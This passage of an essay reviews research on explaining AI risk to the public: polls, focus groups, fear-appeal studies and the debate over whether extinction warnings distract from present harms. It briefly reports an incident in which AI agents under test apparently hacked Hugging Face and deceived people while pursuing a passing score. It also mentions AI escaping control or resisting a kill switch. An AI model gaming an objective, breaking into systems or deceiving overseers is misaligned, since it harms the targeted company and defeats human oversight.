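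The third reason is that people respond better to things they can relate to their own lives. A parent can imagine losing a child more easily than an AI takeover, which nobody has lived through. The paper supports this with Google search data. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, when news outlets reported that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time, though they had stayed near zero even when the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction in 2023.

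The search data is suggestive, but the paper acknowledges that search patterns are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting action. It also says that its psychological explanations come from research on other subjects, and that nobody had shown that they apply to messages about AI. Travis M.'s findings raise a doubt about the third explanation. In that study, 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and only 2.4% were more worried about themselves than about society. However, people who worry about society may still act only for themselves.

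Seismic's focus groups complicate the case for jobs as well. The jobs theme did best in the test of what would make people act, but focus group participants rarely connected a threat to their own job with politics. They cared deeply about work, but often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position.

### People who rejected the 2023 statement

Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the CAIS statement on extinction without any introduction. In its first survey, 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

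In the follow-up on reasons, about 11% of all respondents objected that other problems mattered more, many of them naming climate change, and about 7% said that AI would not cause extinction. Fewer people rejected the statement out of disbelief than its critics might expect. But it is easy to agree with a sentence in a survey, and the 59% may include many people who would never think about the matter again.

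Part of the dispute about priorities came from the statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. People can reject that comparison and still want action on AI. Rethink Priorities suggests that such comparisons might provoke a backlash but could also make the scale of the claim clear. Without them, readers might think the warning was about something less serious, such as job losses.

Some readers who rejected the risk of extinction were worried about AI for other reasons. One wrote that people were in much more danger from governments using AI against their own citizens. An article that opened with misuse would probably have kept that reader longer.

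Others said AI was not a threat yet, and many seemed to think this settled the matter. One remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". A writer who opens with extinction therefore has to explain soon why anyone should worry now. A recent incident helps with this because it shows AI already behaving in a way its makers did not intend, but it does not address the objection that climate change is more urgent.

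### An incident in place of a warning

Engagious held its focus groups in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. These were dial tests, in which participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), one order of topics worked with both sexes and both political camps:

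1. Current problems, such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. An emerging problem, the July incident in which AI models that OpenAI was testing attacked the company Hugging Face.
3. Future problems, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or to gain power over others, or AI itself becomes a threat to humanity.
4. Specific things that government could do, such as testing AI systems for risks and requiring companies to have a "kill switch".

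In July, the first version of the script tried to make catastrophe believable by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who all run companies that build AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By the August groups, much more had come out about the attack on Hugging Face, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with it. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that catastrophic risks no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering to liberals or conservatives.

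Engagious does not explain why the executives failed to persuade conservatives. One possible reason is that people question the motives of someone who warns about a product they sell. For example, when Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger wrote in September that AI could kill all humans, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people widely treated the post as either a terrible communications mistake or calculated fear marketing. They were discussing Anthropic's motives instead of whether Hubinger was right. An incident is harder to dismiss in this way, particularly when it embarrasses the company involved.

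The Engagious results are a reason to test the incident further, but they are weak evidence that it caused the change. Engagious gives no figures for the "sizable persuasive effect", and doesn't report how many people took part or who paid for the work. It was looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, which may have affected how it read the reactions. It also made other changes between rounds that could have helped. The August script admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising.

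The focus groups also can't show that an explanation should open with the incident, because the recommended script opens with everyday concerns. Engagious assumed from the start that it needed to win people's trust with familiar problems before mentioning catastrophe, and it doesn't report trying any other order. A listener who already worries about a child's schoolwork may be more open to a story about rogue software, but the story might work just as well on its own.

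Opening with the incident also risks distorting it. The short version, in which an AI escapes, hacks a company and deceives people, is accurate but incomplete. After hearing about the incident, participants brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Mission: Impossible*, although the script had encouraged this by mentioning Hollywood. Adding one sentence on METR's finding that the agents were trying to get a passing score makes the story less like a film and shows readers how a dull aim can lead a machine to do something alarming.

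### Concern that is already there

Polls from 2026 suggest that most Americans don't find talk of extinction or loss of control absurd, so there is less reason to open with jobs or a recent incident instead. In September, 73% told a Quinnipiac University Poll that they were concerned about a potential threat to human survival from AI. In October, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

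The AI Policy Institute, which carries out research and polling on advanced AI, asked about control in a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June. It found that:

- 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.
- 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it.
- 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it.

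Support differed little by party, with 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans agreeing with the statement about loss of control. These figures probably overstate conviction, because people tend to agree with statements in surveys. The question about Congress also combined two claims, so anyone who was unsure how serious the risk was but thought Congress should look into it could not say so.

In the same survey, support for banning local data centres depended on the alternative offered. When the alternative was allowing them with no AI rules, 57% chose the ban, compared with 38% when the alternative was allowing them with safety rules. Seismic's respondents were also choosing between alternatives, so existential risk might have ranked higher against less popular options.

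When people can support both, they don't always put protecting jobs ahead of keeping AI under control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. GZERO Media (2026) describes a survey in which many respondents brought up scenarios where AI "takes control" as a major source of anxiety.

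People are much less likely to think of AI as a cause of human extinction when nobody mentions it. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years, without suggesting any. It estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. However, in five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, *Beliefs about the end of humanity* found that people consider preventing extinction a priority for society and think it deserves far more resources. Many readers may therefore care about extinction but not connect it with AI, and an introduction is supposed to explain that connection.

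Political differences have appeared in some polls but not others. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. This split came during three years of prominent warnings, which fits what Engagious found about the company heads, but other events in those years could also explain it.

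### Did worry about loss of control collapse?

Some supporters of a focus on everyday harms say the Seismic Foundation found that public concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, despite warnings about extinction. If this were true, it would be a strong reason to suspect that the warnings weren't working.

Seismic's own paper, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, contradicts the claim that concern about loss of control has fallen. It describes that concern as "holding steady" at around 60% in various polls, including Seismic's five-country survey of June 2025. Seismic Foundation's announcement of the survey, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), lists the main findings, and a fall is not among them. Seismic had good reason to publicise one, since it would have supported the argument that talk of extinction had failed.

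Other polling from the same summer doesn't fit a collapse either, at least in the United States. In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans*, a survey of 1,509 Americans, 69% were concerned about AI dominating humans. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that 85% were concerned about losing human oversight in the use of AI.

An apparent fall in concern can also come from how pollsters group the answers. In the question about domination, the 69% consists of 21% who were extremely concerned, 20% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. If one pollster counted all three groups and another counted only the first two, concern would seem to fall from 69% to 41% without anyone changing their mind. It is not clear whether the 36% arose in this way, but a fall of that size should not guide the choice of opening unless both figures came from the same question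 with the same answer options.

The steady 60% is still a disappointment for people who hoped warnings would spread alarm. It means that by 2025 the warnings had neither raised concern much nor reduced it.

### What an opening about jobs leaves out

Some people open with jobs because they are worried about jobs. AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* includes a call to present AI as an issue "affecting people's material lives" rather than as something abstract and technical. Opening with jobs is candid in that case, but it is more questionable when the writer mainly fears extinction and uses jobs to get the reader's attention.

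One objection to opening with everyday concerns is that it hides the main claim. Readers who stop early never learn of it, and those who continue may feel tricked when the subject changes to human extinction. In 2023, Dan Hendrycks of CAIS defended talking plainly about extinction, arguing that the public deserves to know the stakes. The objection also matters in practice because the problems need different remedies. Retraining can help a lorry driver whose job disappears, but it does nothing to stop an AI that its makers can't control.

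Seismic replies in its paper that some remedies would address both present harms and catastrophic risks. Anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection, all of which might also help prevent a catastrophe. Seismic compares joining these concerns to the way air quality, biodiversity and energy security came together as "the environment", though it offers the comparison as a guide to thinking, not a prediction. It also acknowledges that campaigns could stop at shallow measures, such as age limits on chatbots, which might satisfy the public without helping to control more dangerous systems.

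Some evidence suggests that stalling is the normal outcome. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), a writer from Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, discusses resistance to particular harms from AI. In one case, police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit, after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The writer thinks such protests matter but calls them "disparate and localized" and finds that they have not yet grown into a movement about larger risks. Seismic would answer that campaigners have to make the connection deliberately.

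How much the choice of opening matters depends on what the explanation is for. In Engagious's first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaigner who only wants those policies can leave extinction out. But a person can support a kill switch without knowing why an AI might resist one, so a writer who wants readers to understand AI risk can't count that support as success.

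An explanation could also open with loss of control. "Companies are trying to build AI that they may be unable to control" states the central worry, and the AI Policy Institute's results suggest that most voters would take it seriously. It is closer to the real claim about AI risk than an opening about jobs would be, and readers don't have to believe in extinction to keep reading. But "control" is vague. Some readers will think of a chatbot that ignores instructions, and others of machines that rule the world, so the writer soon has to explain how bad the loss of control could be.

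## Do warnings of catastrophe make people give up or look away?

On average, frightening messages make people more willing to act, and they work better when they also describe a remedy. Psychologists have tested this for more than sixty years, but mostly on health risks, where the remedy is usually something one person can do, such as getting a vaccination. Individuals have no equivalent remedy for superintelligence. People who expect talk of extinction to cause denial or despair usually rely on either a theory about efficacy or a theory about death, and the first has held up better.

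### Threat and efficacy

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, developed the "extended parallel process model" in the early 1990s. According to the model, people respond to a frightening message in stages (Witte, 1995, *Generating Effective Risk Messages*).

1. They judge the threat, asking how serious it is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the message.
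2. If the threat worries them, they judge efficacy, which has two parts. Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action would work, and self-efficacy is the belief that they could carry it out.
3. If efficacy seems greater than the threat, they try to control the danger. Someone who fears skin cancer puts on sunscreen.
4. If the threat seems greater than efficacy, they try to control their fear instead. They avoid the subject, deny the danger or decide that the message is manipulating them.

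In Witte's model, people switch from controlling the danger to controlling their fear when the threat reaches a level called the critical point. To use invented numbers, if someone rates their efficacy at 5 out of 10, raising the threat from 2 to 4 would make them more likely to act, but raising it to 7 would make them give up. A writer who makes the threat sound worse without offering a better remedy could therefore spoil a message that was working.

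In this model, denial and fatalism both come from facing a large threat with no convincing remedy, while indifference comes from not feeling threatened. In 1988 US officials advised 80 million households to test their homes for radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer. The tests were cheap and simple, but the public hardly responded, because people didn't think the gas threatened them. By the same reasoning, a list of things to do about AI won't interest a reader who isn't worried yet.

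Superintelligence looks like a danger that would push people into controlling their fear. Witte puts reactor accidents and fallout from nuclear weapons in this group, because people dread them and know little about how to protect themselves. But Witte also counts both denial and angry protest by a reactor's neighbours as fear control. Counting protest seems wrong for a danger that nobody can remove alone, since protest may be the most practical way to reduce it. After the Chernobyl disaster, pollsters asked people near two French nuclear plants what they wanted to know. Only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened.

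### What experiments on frightening messages found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments on 248 separate samples, totalling 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a fear appeal scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 for messages that included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 for messages without one.

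These results support a mild version of Witte's theory, in which efficacy makes a frightening message work better, but not the stronger claim that a frightening message without it backfires. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked at many kinds of message, recommended action and audience and found none for which fear appeals reliably backfired. Very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones, with a difference of −0.05. But that comparison used only 21 samples, and its margin of error ran from −0.34 to 0.24, so very frightening messages could be noticeably worse or better.

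A message can leave out efficacy even when its readers know of a remedy. A smoker who reads a frightening leaflet knows that quitting would help, even if the leaflet doesn't mention it, but someone who reads that AI may kill everyone may have no idea what would help. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) dealt with part of this problem by including only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did. In the six studies that qualified, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, by 0.31 standard deviations. This suggests that fear without efficacy achieves little, though six studies are not many.

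Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined the two kinds of efficacy separately across 158 comparisons. Telling people that the remedy worked increased a message's effect, but telling them they could carry it out made no detectable difference. For AI risk, this suggests that explaining how safety tests or a treaty would reduce the danger matters more than assuring readers that a petition is easy to sign.

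In the same analysis, the effect was 0.55 for messages about cancer but only 0.06 for messages about the environment. This is less encouraging for anyone writing about AI risk, because environmental messages are probably the closest comparison, since one person's behaviour makes so little difference in either case. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a larger effect, 0.24, for environmental and social topics, but they also counted changes in attitude, whereas Bigsby and Albarracín counted only intentions and behaviour.

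People may look away from a warning because they feel powerless rather than because they are afraid. *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy* (2021) tested Witte's model during the COVID-19 pandemic. As the model predicts, more frightened people intended to do more to protect themselves, and those intentions predicted what they later did. But frightened people were no more likely than others to avoid the subject or disparage the message, and on some measures they were less likely to. People with low perceived efficacy were more likely to do so. If the same is true of AI, making the danger sound milder will do little for readers who feel powerless.

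### Do reminders of death close people's minds?

Terror management theory holds that people control their anxiety about death by protecting their self-esteem and holding on to a culture or set of beliefs that gives life lasting meaning. It also holds that they defend those beliefs more strongly when reminded of death. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the Seismic paper in which extinction messages ranked last, uses this theory to explain why such messages fail. It predicts that most people will dismiss a line like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" once the first shock has passed, and suggests that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable of engaging with it".

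This argument relies heavily on a theory whose best-known result has been hard to repeat. In the original experiment, Americans who had thought about their own death showed a stronger preference for a writer who praised the United States over one who criticised it. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment in 21 laboratories with more than 2,200 people. About half the laboratories followed a procedure that the original researchers had helped to refine, and the rest worked from the published method. Neither group found the effect. At least one of the original researchers had warned against running the study around the 2016 presidential election, which could have changed how Americans reacted to essays praising or criticising the country.

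Other attempts to replicate the effect also failed. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, pooled their own results and found no effect distinguishable from zero. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports failures with 101 people in Norway and 784 in the United States. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* describes a reanalysis of the 21-laboratory data under many sets of assumptions, and most of these analyses gave evidence against the effect.

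Some evidence still supports the theory. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025) reviewed more than 600 studies and concluded that some probably reflect real effects, although most were too small to be reliable and many of the results may be spurious. It advises researchers to expect a correlation of about 0.18, meaning that a reminder of death would explain roughly 3% of the variation in people's answers. Rife (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, describes a successful replication across 22 laboratories, in which reminders of death made people think about death. But the Seismic argument also requires that such thoughts make people defensive, and that defensive people reject the warning.

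Tannenbaum and colleagues tested something closer to that last step, because 89 of their 248 samples saw messages that mentioned death. They found no reliable difference in effect between these messages and the others. One comparison differed in the direction the theory predicts. When a message asked people to give up something that boosted their self-esteem, such as tanning, the average effect was −0.11 if it mentioned death and 0.48 if it didn't. But this comparison included only 24 samples, and the margins of error overlap.

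Readers of AI warnings haven't turned away on average either. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, readers' estimates of the danger rose even after they read Yudkowsky's article calling for a shutdown. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about AI risks, and every story increased concern. However, these studies would miss people who would have closed the page at the headline.

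### An Oxford experiment with fear and hope

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about AI risk. All three warned that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or because people lost control of them. The fear article discussed only the risks, the hope article stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

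| Question | Effect of the articles | What went with a higher answer |
|---|---|---|
| How great is the existential risk from AI? | Fear raised answers most, then mixed, then hope | Feeling afraid, finding the article credible |
| Should a federal agency regulate AI? | All three raised support, with no significant difference between them | Feeling afraid, finding the article credible, believing regulation would work |
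| Should some AI development pause for six months? | Fear raised support most | Feeling afraid, and not feeling hopeful |
| Will you read or talk about AI risks in the next six months? | Fear and hope both raised intentions slightly | Feeling either emotion strongly |

Of those who read the fear article, 9% called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. The share who called it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. If the four groups were the same size, the 9% represents about 27 people, and the seven-point gap is too large to attribute to chance. Still, about nine in ten readers of the fear article chose an answer lower than "extremely high".

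People who read the fear article said they were more likely to look for information and start conversations, which counts against the idea that fear makes people avoid the subject. But these were only intentions, and the effects were small. Roniger's results also don't show whether readers gave up, since someone who became more worried and lost all hope would be recorded only as more worried.

Support for regulation was highest after the hope article, though the lead over the other two could be due to chance. Readers of the hope article were more confident that regulation would work and found the article more credible, which fits the finding that people respond to information about whether a remedy is effective. Hopeful feelings don't seem to account for the higher support. The mixed article presented the threat first and the remedy second, as a classic fear appeal does, but it didn't clearly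 do better than the others on any question.

A reader from the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out that something other than emotion could have caused the differences, since each tone had only one article. Roniger agreed, but had written all three articles to keep them comparable and, to isolate the effect of emotion, had asked participants how they felt. That helps only partly, because Roniger could not assign feelings at random. A person who already wanted regulation may have found the article more credible for that reason.

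Roniger also acknowledges that this was a first study of this kind, written over one summer, and that it tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Roniger asks readers to interpret the results with caution and declines to draw solid recommendations from them. Republicans tended to see more risk from AI than others did but were less supportive of regulating it, a finding that deserves a follow-up. If they doubt that regulation works, frightening them further is unlikely to increase their support for it.

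### What climate research adds

Climate researchers have argued about fear for longer, and have measured effort and despair as well as opinions. O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole (2009), in *Fear Won't Do It*, studied how people reacted to images and symbols of climate change. Frightening images caught people's attention but generally did little to make them feel personally engaged. The images that made climate change seem most important also tended to make people feel helpless. This is close to what Witte would predict, though feeling engaged by a picture is different from supporting a policy.

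Some climate warnings may even increase disbelief. Big Think's *Study Finds That Fear Won’t Don’t Do It* reported on research at Berkeley that recommended less emphasis on the threat and more on clear, realistic policies. In those small experiments, dire messages made people more sceptical if they strongly believed the world is fair. An average can obscure a reaction like this, because people who become more worried offset those who become more doubtful.

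Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues ran a far larger test for "Addressing climate change with behavioral science" (2024), comparing eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A different intervention came first on each measure.

- Belief in climate change rose most, by 2.3%, when the researchers made the problem feel closer to people's own lives.
- Support for climate policy rose most, by 2.6%, when people wrote a letter to a member of a future generation.
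- Willingness to share climate information on social media rose most, by 12.1%, after a message that provoked negative emotions.
- Nothing increased the number of trees people earned by working through a tedious task, and several interventions reduced it.

A campaigner who judged these messages by how often people shared them would have chosen the gloomy one, even though it did not rank first for belief or policy support. Campaigners could easily make the same mistake with AI, since a frightening post can reach millions. The tree-planting result also fits the tiny effect that Bigsby and Albarracín found for environmental messages.

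Climate researchers have also measured hopelessness directly. In a 2021 study, Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and 56% agreed that humanity is doomed. More than 45% said their feelings about climate change affected their daily lives. Distress was greater among those who thought their governments were failing to respond, though a survey can't show which caused which. Pollsters could easily ask the same questions about AI. Researchers in the AI experiments described so far asked mainly about probability, concern and policy, so they would often have counted an explanation as successful even if it convinced a reader that humanity was doomed.

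Measuring belief, policy support and effort separately works well for AI too, but the effects are probably different in size from those found for climate change. Many people settled their views on climate change years ago, often along party lines, while opinions about AI are newer and may be easier to shift. Preventing each fraction of a degree of warming also does some good, whereas someone who believes that superintelligence will either kill everyone or not may see less point in a small contribution.

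### Giving readers something to do

Critics who say that warnings about AI make people hopeless can point to Eliezer Yudkowsky's post "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", published on 1 April 2022. He wrote that humanity was very unlikely to survive, but that people should keep working to improve the odds a little, so as to die with more dignity. Readers argued about how much of it was an April Fools' joke, and some found it demoralising.

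80,000 Hours has tried a more encouraging approach. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) offers seven projects for people who can't switch to working on AI full time. The first three are talking candidly with friends, family and colleagues, speaking up on social media, and contacting elected representatives. Wiblin advises people to pick one and start this week.

Before the list, Wiblin argues that public pressure could work. He says that only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence, and that the machines they need come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations. The US government could therefore stop the race if it made this its top priority, and politicians fear being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about. This is an argument for response efficacy, the kind that strengthened fear appeals in Bigsby and Albarracín's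 analysis. But Wiblin adds that if China refused to slow down, the United States could offer concessions, make threats or, as a last resort, sabotage Chinese projects, a prospect some readers will find frightening in itself.

Research on fear appeals better supports the suggestions that call for a single act. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.43 for messages that recommended doing something once and 0.21 for those that recommended doing it repeatedly. Writing to a representative can be a single act, as it was for viewers of the Siliconversations video. Wiblin advises posting repeatedly on social media, which he concedes can feel tedious.

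A letter about AI also differs from most remedies in health campaigns because it does almost nothing to protect the person who writes it. Suppose a million letters together reduced the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. On average, each letter would reduce everyone's risk by one in 100 million. That is negligible for the writer, but across eight billion people it is equivalent to saving 80 lives. (The figures are invented, and the real effect of a letter could be zero.) Appealing only to readers' own safety therefore makes action look pointless. Readers have a better reason to act when an explanation reminds them of everyone else. Wiblin similarly acknowledges that each person has a modest effect but argues that the public as a whole could have an enormous one.

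To test whether a list like this relieves fatalism, researchers could give everyone the same explanation of AI risk and randomly vary the ending: no advice, only the list, only the reasons why public pressure might work, or both the list and the reasons. They would need to ask about hopelessness as well as concern, and record who contacted a representative. They should also ask what people think one email can achieve, because someone who believes it will stop superintelligence would feel less hopeless but misunderstand what stopping it takes.

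## Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

In June 2023, weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday. AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* reproduces their two main complaints. The first is that the idea of AI as an all-powerful machine makes countries race to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the companies. The second is that this idea lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion while others go unheard.

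Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American. They list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that cheats workers of their wages. They argue that AI companies publish bad science that draws regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. They also compare language models to Magic 8 Balls, the fortune-telling toys. That comparison looks weak now that AI agents have broken into another company's computers, but the rest of their argument doesn't depend on it.

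The complaint is strongest when it assumes that everyone who warns of extinction is sincere. Attention and money are limited, and people take cues from one another about what deserves them, as Blake Richards and colleagues argued in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*. A few famous scientists could therefore shift the whole conversation, and the people AI already harms, who often have little power, would have to wait. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls this "deferred justice".

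These critics want more attention for AI's present harms, unlike the people who rejected the 2023 statement because they thought climate change mattered more than AI. Their complaint combines three claims, which need different evidence:

- Talk of extinction makes the public less concerned about present harms.
- It draws money and policymakers' attention away from them.
- It serves the interests of AI companies.

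Companies could profit from talk of extinction, for example, even if the public worried about biased software as much as ever.

### What the headlines changed

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction reduces public concern about present harms. They ran three survey experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3. They preregistered all three, recording their predictions before collecting any answers.

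Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risk, present harms or AI's benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ between groups in subject but not in tone or politics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing certain outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how great their impact would be. Only Study 3 included all three questions.

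The headlines about existential risk did make catastrophe seem more possible. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. The same headlines had these effects on ratings of present harms:

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
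| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested 69 predictions. At the usual threshold of 0.05, that many tests would produce three or four false alarms on average if the headlines had no effect.

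Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is clearly more than chance. The one decrease, of 0.42 points, was in Study 2, where people who had read about existential risk thought present harms would matter less if they happened. It just missed the threshold for statistical significance but could well be real, since losing a job may seem minor to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the same people rated present harms as, if anything, more likely, and the decrease did not recur in Study 3.

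Study 3 differed somewhat from Study 2. It had no British participants, so it would have missed an effect confined to Britain, and its participants rated every statement rather than one from each category. Weighting the two results equally gives a small average fall, about 0.16 points on the ten-point scale. The margins of error implied by Study 3's P-values also make a fall of much more than 0.2 points unlikely on any of its ten-point ratings.

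The impact ratings may be a rough measure. Participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and that present harms were more likely, which makes sense. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they were picturing human extinction.

The experiments are good evidence that reading a few headlines doesn't make people less worried about present harms during a survey, but they can't show the effect of years of warnings. The ratings also let people worry more about every danger at once, while a voter or a newspaper editor has to choose among them. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings and petition signatures in the earlier studies, but they judged distraction by the ratings. A stricter test would ask people to divide 100 points among AI's dangers, then ask them to do it again a month later.

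Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", once made the distraction argument. In 2023 he called long-term concerns valid but said that people had "strategically deployed" them to divert attention from present harms, as Techdirt reported. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out, Narayanan wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He also no longer thought that campaigners and policymakers had been distracted. In his view, groups worried about extinction and groups worried about bias had often benefited from each other's work, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

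### Money and laws

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Torben Swoboda and six other philosophers and researchers reconstruct the distraction argument from newspaper articles and interviews as two premises and a conclusion.

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
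2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues consider whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. For instance, funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT more simply explains both the funding and the fear. They reject the second premise because attention isn't always zero-sum, and concern about one danger of AI can lead people to worry about others. They find the argument largely unsupported, though they concede some distraction is possible.

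Their reconstruction makes the critics' case harder to prove than it needs to be, because any one of the four effects could cause some distraction. Warnings may also have attracted investment even if there is no evidence that they did. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that over the past decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. People who came through the programmes they funded found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. But this money was diverted from present harms only if the donors would otherwise have spent it on reducing those harms, which is far from obvious for people who gave because they feared extinction.

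Groups that work on present harms also kept raising money after extinction became news. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. Hanna's institute got $1.1 million over two years. In November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Grants take months to arrange, though, so these rule out a sudden collapse in funding but not a slow decline.

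Governments have acted on both present harms and the risk of extinction. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. At the British government's AI Safety Summit days later, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation.

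American state legislators have spent most of their time on issues other than extinction. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new AI laws by 1 July. Companion chatbots were the most common subject, with 14 laws. Rules for the most advanced models moved slowly. California and New York had passed such laws in 2025, and only Illinois was about to join them.

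Yet Babwah Brennen also describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against discrimination by algorithms, including in Colorado, which drastically cut back its 2024 law. A count of laws on present harms can therefore look encouraging even as the people Hanna and Bender worry about lose protection. Talk of extinction is an unlikely cause. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a challenge to state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome" but exempted child safety laws, and Babwah Brennen thinks this pressure helped shape what states passed. AEI's *More than 1000 AI bills later* suggests another likely cause, that states regulate where harms are easy to see. Discrimination by algorithms can be hard to see, since a person refused a flat by an algorithm may never find out why.

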